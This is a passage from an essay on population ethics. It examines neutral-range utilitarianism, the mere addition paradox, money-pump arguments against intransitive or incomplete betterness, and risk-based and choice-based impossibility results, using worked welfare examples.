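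Adding people can offset large losses to those who already exist. Compare a world where Adam has welfare 30 and Eve has 40 with a world of 102 people, including Adam and Eve, who all have welfare 3. With *w* = 1, the scores are 68 and 204, so the larger world ranks higher. With *w* = 3, the scores are 64 and 0, so the smaller world ranks higher. Because the ranking depends on *w*, the worlds are on a par, even though Adam and Eve lose most of their welfare in the larger one.

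Broome worries about what this means for climate change, which will probably change the size of the population as well as harm people. Steele, in *Neutrality and Longtermism*, quotes him as saying that neutrality would force us to conclude that "global warming is probably not bad, but neutral". Steele replies that neutrality is less greedy if we compare populations of the same size by their total welfare, even when they contain different people. Neutral-range utilitarianism already does this, because *w* cancels out when the populations are the same size. If warming changed who existed but not how many, and lowered total welfare, it would make the world worse.

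If the neutral range starts at 0, adding people can offset a loss to others only up to the total welfare of the added people. For example, adding Cain at welfare 3 can offset a loss of 1 to Eve but not a loss of 4. This limit can be very high if enough people are added.

Broome's theory doesn't do better in practice. If levels 1 and 3 are both candidates for his single neutral level, it is indeterminate whether the world of 102 people is better or worse than the world of two. He accepts that vagueness is as greedy as incommensurateness, but thinks this is no objection to his theory because he doesn't offer vagueness as an interpretation of neutrality. That defence is fair, but the vagueness weakens the complaint that the results for global warming are incredible, since he can't say that they are determinately bad either.

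### How much of the asymmetry survives?

Adding a life at −5 changes the score by −5 − *w*, which is a loss for every *w* from 0 to 4. So neutral-range utilitarianism implies that adding miserable people makes the world worse, as the asymmetry requires. But adding a life at 9 changes the score by 9 − *w*, which is always a gain, so adding very happy people makes the world better. The theory therefore supports the other half of the asymmetry, that adding happy people is neutral, only for lives within the neutral range.

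To make adding happy people neutral however happy they are, we could remove the upper limit of the neutral range. Qizilbash considers how to do this on a different account of parity, which treats it as a rough kind of equality. In the original version of that account, if two things are on a par, any significant improvement to one makes it better than the other, so Broome objected that the neutral range would be too narrow. In an adjusted version, only some significant changes have this effect. Adding a miserable life can then make the world worse, even if adding a flourishing life does not make it better.

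If neutral-range utilitarianism has no upper limit, so that every positive benchmark is permissible, then no larger population can be better than a smaller one, however much happier everyone in it is. Suppose two people live at 1, and we can raise them both to 100 while adding a third person at 100. With a benchmark of *w*, the score changes by 298 − *w*. This is a loss if *w* is above 298, so the change is not an improvement. Ruling out such high benchmarks would bring back an upper limit.

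Even in the ordinary range, happy lives matter more than the asymmetry suggests. Suppose we add one person at −1 and another at 3. The score changes by (−1 − *w*) + (3 − *w*), or 2 − 2*w*. This is a gain if *w* is below 1 and a loss if *w* is above 1, so the new world is on a par with the old one. Adding only the miserable person would have made the world worse, but adding the happy one as well means it is not worse. Many people who accept the asymmetry would say that one child's happiness can't make up for another's misery. The repaired person-affecting view also implies this, because it counts the harm of 1 to the miserable person but no benefit to the happy one. But every generation will include some miserable people. If the happiness of the others could never offset their misery, then as far as the new people's welfare is concerned, it would always be better to have no next generation.

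Another problem arises in choosing between adding one person at −5 and adding a hundred people at 3. With *w* = 4, the score changes by −9 and −100 respectively, so it is permissible to prefer adding the miserable person. With *w* = 0, it changes by −5 and 300. The two additions are therefore incommensurate, which Rabinowicz admits may seem implausible. If 4 were the only neutral level, adding the miserable person would be better than adding the hundred. According to *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, theories with a single fixed level cannot avoid certain repugnant and sadistic conclusions.

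In *Getting Personal*, Rabinowicz (2022) explores a different interpretation of the neutral range, in which it contains only lives that are neither better nor worse *for the person* than not existing. Some of these lives can still be better than others, as long as they are incommensurate with nonexistence rather than equal to it. Every life that is good for the person makes the world better, so adding a miserable person can no longer be on a par with adding happy ones. But this entirely gives up the claim that adding happy people is neutral.

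This view also leads to the repugnant conclusion, since enough barely good lives will be better than any given population of excellent ones. In 2009 Rabinowicz thought this would not be very repugnant, because a wide range of neutral lives would separate good lives from bad ones. He later became less confident. A life spent almost entirely in a coma, with one brief pleasure, might be slightly better than nonexistence, and a similar life with one brief pain might be slightly worse. If such lives are possible, good lives can be only marginally better than bad ones, and the conclusion is as repugnant as before.

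### Back to the mere addition paradox

The benchmarks can also be applied to Parfit's three outcomes.

| Outcome | Who exists | Score | *w* = 0 | *w* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 people at 10 | 20 − 2*w* | 20 | 12 |
| A+ | 2 at 10 and 2 at 3 | 26 − 4*w* | 26 | 10 |
| B | 4 at 8 | 32 − 4*w* | 32 | 16 |

A+ is on a par with A and worse than B, but this doesn't imply that B is better than A. With a range from 0 to 4, B is still better than A, because its two extra people have lives well above the range. For B to be only on a par with A, the range would have to extend above 6.

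The range does block the argument for the repugnant conclusion. If we keep doubling the population and lowering the common level by a fifth, the first three populations after A are better than A. The fourth has 32 people at about 4.1. With *w* = 4 it scores only about 3, compared with 12 for A, so it is on a par with A, and so is every later population. Z is therefore neither better nor worse than A, which many people will find almost as hard to believe as Z being better.

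Rabinowicz cannot say that A is better than B without giving up one of the other two judgements. Temkin can accept all three, and the narrow person-affecting view supports each of them. A is better than B because the original pair would each be 2 worse off in B, and the extra people don't make up for that. The earlier case for B over A+ still holds, because the same four people exist in both. A+ is not worse than A, because the original pair lose nothing and the extra people are not harmed.

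The same reasoning makes A better than Z, provided the original pair still exist in Z. It doesn't help with Muñoz's hundred worlds, which have no people in common, so nobody is better off in World 1 than in World 100. To say that World 1 is better, Temkin has to rely on something else, such as his principle that vast numbers of barely good lives sometimes can't make up for a great loss of quality.

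## Can someone with such rankings choose rationally?

Arguments about rational choice usually concern preferences, whereas Temkin and Rabinowicz make claims about which outcomes are better. The idea that people ought to prefer the better outcome connects the two. Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, cites Franz Brentano and A. C. Ewing, who define the better thing as, roughly, the one we ought to prefer. If betterness is circular, so are the preferences of anyone who prefers as they ought. If such preferences are irrational, we have a reason to doubt that betterness is ever circular.

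The connection between betterness and preference is looser for incommensurate outcomes. When neither outcome is better, a duty to prefer the better one doesn't determine which we should prefer, or whether we need a preference at all.

### Pumping the planet

Temkin's planet gives an intransitive ranking but not a circle, because outcomes IV and V are equally good. Raising everyone in V by 1 gives an outcome, V+, that completes the circle.

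| Outcome | Original group | New group |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1000 | does not exist |
| IV | 1100 | 800 |
| V+ | 801 | 1101 |

On the narrow person-affecting view, V+ is better than IV because the new group gains 301 and the original group loses only 299. IV is still better than I, and I is better than V+, just as it was better than V.

Suppose the planet's planners have chosen I, and nobody in the new group exists yet. An exploiter offers the planners three swaps, each of which lowers the welfare of every member of the original group by 1 unit.

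| Step | Plan | Original group | New group | Why the planners accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | I | 1000 | does not exist | |
| First swap | IV | 1099 | 800 | the original group gains 99 |
| Second swap | V+ | 799 | 1101 | the new group gains 301, the original group loses 300 |
| Third swap | I | 997 | does not exist | the original group gains 198 |

The planners are back at the plan they started with, and everyone is 3 units worse off.

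This pump requires the same new people to exist in IV and V+, whichever decisions lead there. If a different history would produce different people, V+ would not be better than IV on this view, and the planners would refuse the second swap. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) discusses the theory that nobody could have come into existence through a different causal history. He finds it dubious because we believe that a person could die in more than one way, and he sees no reason to treat the start of a life differently from its end.

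### Foresight

Planners who know about all three swaps in advance can protect themselves by reasoning backwards. They foresee that they would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave them with I at 997, which is worse than IV. They therefore accept the first swap and refuse the second, paying once for something better than what they started with.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) describes a pump that works even against people who reason backwards. On the planet, the planners again start with I and receive up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the series.

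1. Pay 1 unit to keep I.
2. Swap I for V+ at no charge.
3. Swap I for IV at no charge.

The planners would accept the third offer, because IV is better than I. The second offer is therefore a choice between V+ and IV, and they would choose V+. So the first offer is a choice between V+ and paying to keep I. They pay, because the original group is better off at 999 than at 801. Yet they could have kept I without paying by refusing all three offers.

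An older money pump by Rabinowicz also worked against people who reason backward, but it assumed that they would still trust their own rationality after making an irrational choice. The new pump doesn't need this assumption because every choice that backward reasoning recommends ends the series.

One could argue that the planners were sensible to pay, since they knew they wouldn't stick with I. Gustafsson agrees that the choice was sensible given their preferences, but replies that the circle in those preferences stopped them from sticking with I. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave open whether being exploitable shows that someone is irrational. In his later book, Gustafsson argues that it does, since a person's rationality shouldn't depend on whether they happen to meet an exploiter. On the planet, the complaint doesn't require an exploiter, because the planners knowingly choose an outcome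 in which everyone is worse off than in another available outcome with the same people.

### Do options still matter once they are gone?

The pump relies on comparing outcomes in pairs, but all three plans are available at the start. We can rank them by how far each group falls short of the best it could have had. The original group falls short by 100 in I and by 299 in V+. IV harms the new group, which falls short by 301 because V+ is available. So I is best, then V+, then IV. Planners who use this ranking refuse every offer and keep I without paying anything.

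This defence works only if they keep counting plans they have already rejected. By the third offer, V+ is no longer available. If only I and IV now matter, IV no longer harms the new people and is again better than I, so the pump works as before.

Gustafsson holds instead that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the person can still reach when making it, a principle he calls *decision-tree separability*. He also objects to treating "IV when V+ was available" as a different outcome from IV, because unlimited redescription of this kind could make any series of choices count as rational.

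In an example of Broome's, someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. Gustafsson replies that the cowardice matters, not the list of alternatives. Once we include cowardice in the description of the outcome, we can ask again whether the preferences form a circle.

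This reply is less convincing for the planet. A person can stay at home without cowardice even when mountaineering is possible. But on the narrow person-affecting view, the harm to the new people in IV is the gap between their lives and the better lives they could have had, so nobody could face a choice between V+ and a version of IV that harms no one.

Even so, on this defence "choose the best outcome" is no longer a complete instruction, because which outcome is best depends on which options are available. If only I and IV are possible, the planners should choose IV. If V+ is also possible, they should choose I. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the ranking of two options doesn't depend on a third. The planners also can't find the best plan by comparing two at a time and dropping the worse one. If they start with I and IV, they drop I, then drop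 IV for V+, and miss the plan that is best overall. Arrhenius quotes Temkin's own fear that without transitivity there might be "no rational basis for choosing between virtually any alternatives".

### Swapping Cain

Incommensurate outcomes lead to a different pump. Adam has a welfare level of 3, Eve has a level of 4, and they plan to have Cain, who would have a level of 3. Before conceiving him, they may swap this plan for having no child, which is not worse. They may then swap having no child for having Cain at level 1, which is also not worse. The two swaps leave them with a worse outcome than their original plan.

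Adam and Eve don't have to make both swaps. Gustafsson accepts that an exploiter therefore can't rely on the scheme, but he argues that even the first swap is irrational. Making both swaps is irrational, so at least one of them must be. It can't be the second, because by then Cain at 3 is no longer available and neither remaining plan is better than the other, so it must be the first. The rationality of a choice can't depend on what someone actually does later, so the first swap is irrational even if Adam and Eve would refuse the second.

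He concludes that, as a precaution, they should avoid any choice that might leave them with something worse than they could have now and can't lead to anything better. He then uses this precaution against them in the following series of offers, which ends when they accept one.

| Offer | If they accept | If they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cain at 2 | offer 2 |
| 2 | Cain at 1 | offer 3 |
| 3 | no Cain | offer 4 |
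| 4 | no Cain, and Eve drops to 3.5 | Cain at 3 |

At offer 4 they might choose either plan, because the two are on a par. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave them childless with Eve at 3.5, which is worse than being childless with Eve at 4, and couldn't lead to anything better than being childless with Eve at 4. So they would accept offer 3. At offer 2 they would then face a choice between Cain at 1 and no Cain, and might choose either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore lead to Cain at 1, which is worse than Cain at 2, and couldn't lead to anything better than Cain at 2. So they would accept offer 1, even though refusing every offer would have given Cain a life at 3.

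The weak point of the argument is the precaution. Adam and Eve could refuse all four offers. They accept the first only because they might choose badly later, and if they know what they will do later, they don't obviously need this protection. Gustafsson answers that even if they are certain to refuse Cain at 1, accepting him would not be irrational once Cain at 3 is no longer available. This again relies on decision-tree separability. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay about whether such arguments apply to advanced AI agents, points out that money pumps prove nothing without substantive assumptions, and argues that one of the assumptions needed to establish completeness is probably false.

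A rule against choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down avoids the problem. Under this rule, a couple who have given up Cain at 3 for no Cain will refuse Cain at 1. In the series of four offers, they end up with either no Cain and Eve at 4, or Cain at 3. Gustafsson compares caring about a lost option to caring about sunk costs. The comparison seems weak, because honouring sunk costs often leaves people worse off, while this rule only stops them from ending up with something worse than they could have had.

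Chang's account of commitment offers another reason for looking back. She holds that when two options are on a par, people can commit to one and thereby give themselves a new reason to choose it. If Adam and Eve have committed to having no child, that commitment can count against Cain at 1 even though Cain at 3 is no longer possible. But someone who merely drifted into the first swap has made no such commitment.

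Rabinowicz's model suggests a simpler answer. Adam and Eve can choose one benchmark *w* and keep to it.

| Plan | *w* = 0 | *w* = 2 | *w* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cain at 3 | 10 | 4 | −2 |
| No Cain | 7 | 3 | −1 |
| Cain at 1 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

With *w* = 2 they keep Cain at 3. With *w* = 4 they swap him for no child and stop there. They reach Cain at 1 only if they change benchmarks, for example by using 4 for the first swap and 0 for the second. Rabinowicz suggests that a person undecided between two rankings could make each swap without being irrational, though making both would be irrational. Gustafsson replies that if neither choice is irrational, the irrationality of making both can't guide the person at any moment.

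Even if Gustafsson is right that rational people have complete preferences, it doesn't follow that *betterness* is complete, because different people may permissibly have different complete rankings. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) similarly conclude that arguments like the small-improvement test need not reveal any problem for rational choice. But people who keep to one benchmark are neutral about only one level. For example, a couple who always use *w* = 2 welcome a child at 3 and regret a child at 1.

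### Risk

Choices about having children usually involve risk. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) argue that two plausible principles about risk rule out incommensurate outcomes. To apply their argument here, imagine that a coin toss decides which children Adam and Eve have, with no effect on their own welfare.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Cain at 2 | Abel at 2 |
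| Lottery 2 | Cain at 3 and Abel at 2 | no children |

*Negative dominance* is the principle that one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. On neutral-range utilitarianism, having two children and having none are each on a par with having one in this example. Neither outcome of Lottery 2 therefore beats either outcome of Lottery 1, and by negative dominance Lottery 2 cannot be the better lottery.

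The second principle, *personal good*, applies when each person has the same chance of existing in both lotteries. If everyone's prospects are at least as good in one lottery as in the other, and someone's are better, that lottery is better. Cain and Abel each have a one in two chance of existing in both lotteries. Abel's prospects are the same in both, and Cain's are better in Lottery 2. Personal good therefore implies that Lottery 2 is better, which contradicts negative dominance.

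The argument also assumes that such lotteries are possible and that a slight improvement can leave incommensurate outcomes incommensurate, which defenders of a neutral range can hardly deny. Negative dominance is plausible because, if you know all the chances and how all the outcomes compare, and no outcome of Lottery 2 is better than any outcome of Lottery 1, it is hard to see what could require you to choose Lottery 2. Personal good is attractive because it avoids comparing existence with nonexistence, but some egalitarians reject it because it takes no account of how equal people's lives turn out.

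The benchmarks show why negative dominance might fail. If we average each lottery's scores for the children, Lottery 1 gets 2 − *w* and Lottery 2 gets 2.5 − *w*, so Lottery 2 ranks higher for every *w*. Having both children beats either outcome of Lottery 1 when *w* is below 3, and having no children does when *w* is above 2. So on every benchmark some outcome of Lottery 2 is better than both outcomes of Lottery 1, but it isn't always the same outcome. Tarsney and colleagues formulate a weaker principle that allows for this, and they think believers in incommensurateness will most naturally give up negative dominance. This seems a modest concession, especially as they show that the two principles also conflict in some infinite cases where betterness is complete.

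In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), Lederman constructs a consistent theory of incomplete preferences that keeps negative dominance by weakening independence. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't change which of the two is preferable. But Tarsney and colleagues note that, given plausible further assumptions, the theory becomes inconsistent if the ranking of individual lives can also be incomplete.

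A believer in parity does have to reject another dominance principle, *Super-Strong Pareto*. In *Parity and Pareto*, Hedden distinguishes it from *Strong Pareto*, with which philosophers often confuse it. Under Strong Pareto, an outcome is better if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Super-Strong Pareto replaces "at least as good" with "not worse", which leads to circular rankings. For example, suppose that a banker's life is on a par with both an artist's life and a slightly poorer artist's life.

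| Outcome | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | artist | banker | poorer artist |
| 2 | poorer artist | artist | banker |
| 3 | banker | poorer artist | artist |

Outcome 1 is better than outcome 2 for Adam and not worse for the others. The same is true of outcome 2 over outcome 3 for Eve, and of outcome 3 over outcome 1 for Cain, so Super-Strong Pareto ranks the three outcomes in a cycle. Hedden concludes that the principle is false, and that several influential arguments in population ethics fail because they depend on it. He defends Strong Pareto on the grounds that a benefit to one person breaks a tie, which doesn't apply to parity because parity isn't a tie. But this distinction doesn't resolve the coin-toss case, because Abel's prospects there are exactly equal.

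### The paradoxes as questions about what to choose

Boonin-Vail hoped to solve the mere addition paradox by asking only which choices are wrong, instead of ranking outcomes. Arrhenius proves that a version of the paradox comes back anyway. He does so while accepting that whether a choice is permissible can depend on the other options, and while rejecting a transitivity principle for permissibility that Gregory Kavka had proposed.

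| Population | Who exists |
|---|---|
| Small | 2 people at 10 |
| Mixed | 2 people at 11 and 998 at 0.1 |
| Large | 1,000 people at 0.2 |
| Large+ | 1,000 people at 0.3 |

If all four are available, the argument goes as follows:

1. It is wrong to choose Large, because everyone in Large+ is better off and equally so.
2. If it is wrong to choose Large, it is wrong to choose Mixed, which has the same number of people, a lower average and more inequality.
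3. If it is wrong to choose Mixed, it is wrong to choose Small, because Mixed has two people who are better off than anyone in Small, and the others have lives worth living.
4. If it is wrong to choose Small, it is wrong to choose Large+, because Small contains excellent lives and Large+ only lives barely worth living.

So every choice is wrong, but Arrhenius thinks a plausible morality must always permit at least one. The proof never uses transitivity, and he intends each step to hold whatever other options are available.

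He gives a similar proof about value. Large is better than Mixed, Mixed is better than Small, and Small is better than Large. Denying transitivity removes the contradiction, but whichever of the three we choose, we could have chosen a better one. Suppose we add a fourth option in which everyone is miserable. Choosing it would surely be wrong, but if we say that choosing any of the first three is neither right nor wrong because a better option was available, we must say the same about choosing the fourth.

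Step 3 of the proof about choices fails on both the narrow person-affecting view and neutral-range utilitarianism. If the same people are involved throughout, Small has the least total shortfall from the best each person could have had, so the person-affecting view recommends it. Neutral-range utilitarianism permits either Small or Large+, since neither is worse than any other option, and rules out Mixed and Large.

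Step 3 is the most doubtful of the four, as Arrhenius admits. He reports that we can replace it with weaker conditions and still prove that no morality satisfies every condition. One of the weaker conditions is roughly that, for some number of horrible lives, it would be wrong to add them if we could add people with lives worth living instead. Neutral-range utilitarianism violates even this condition. With *w* = 4, every life at 0.1 lowers the score by 3.9, so adding enough of them ranks below adding any given number of horrible lives. The theory would then permit adding the horrible lives.
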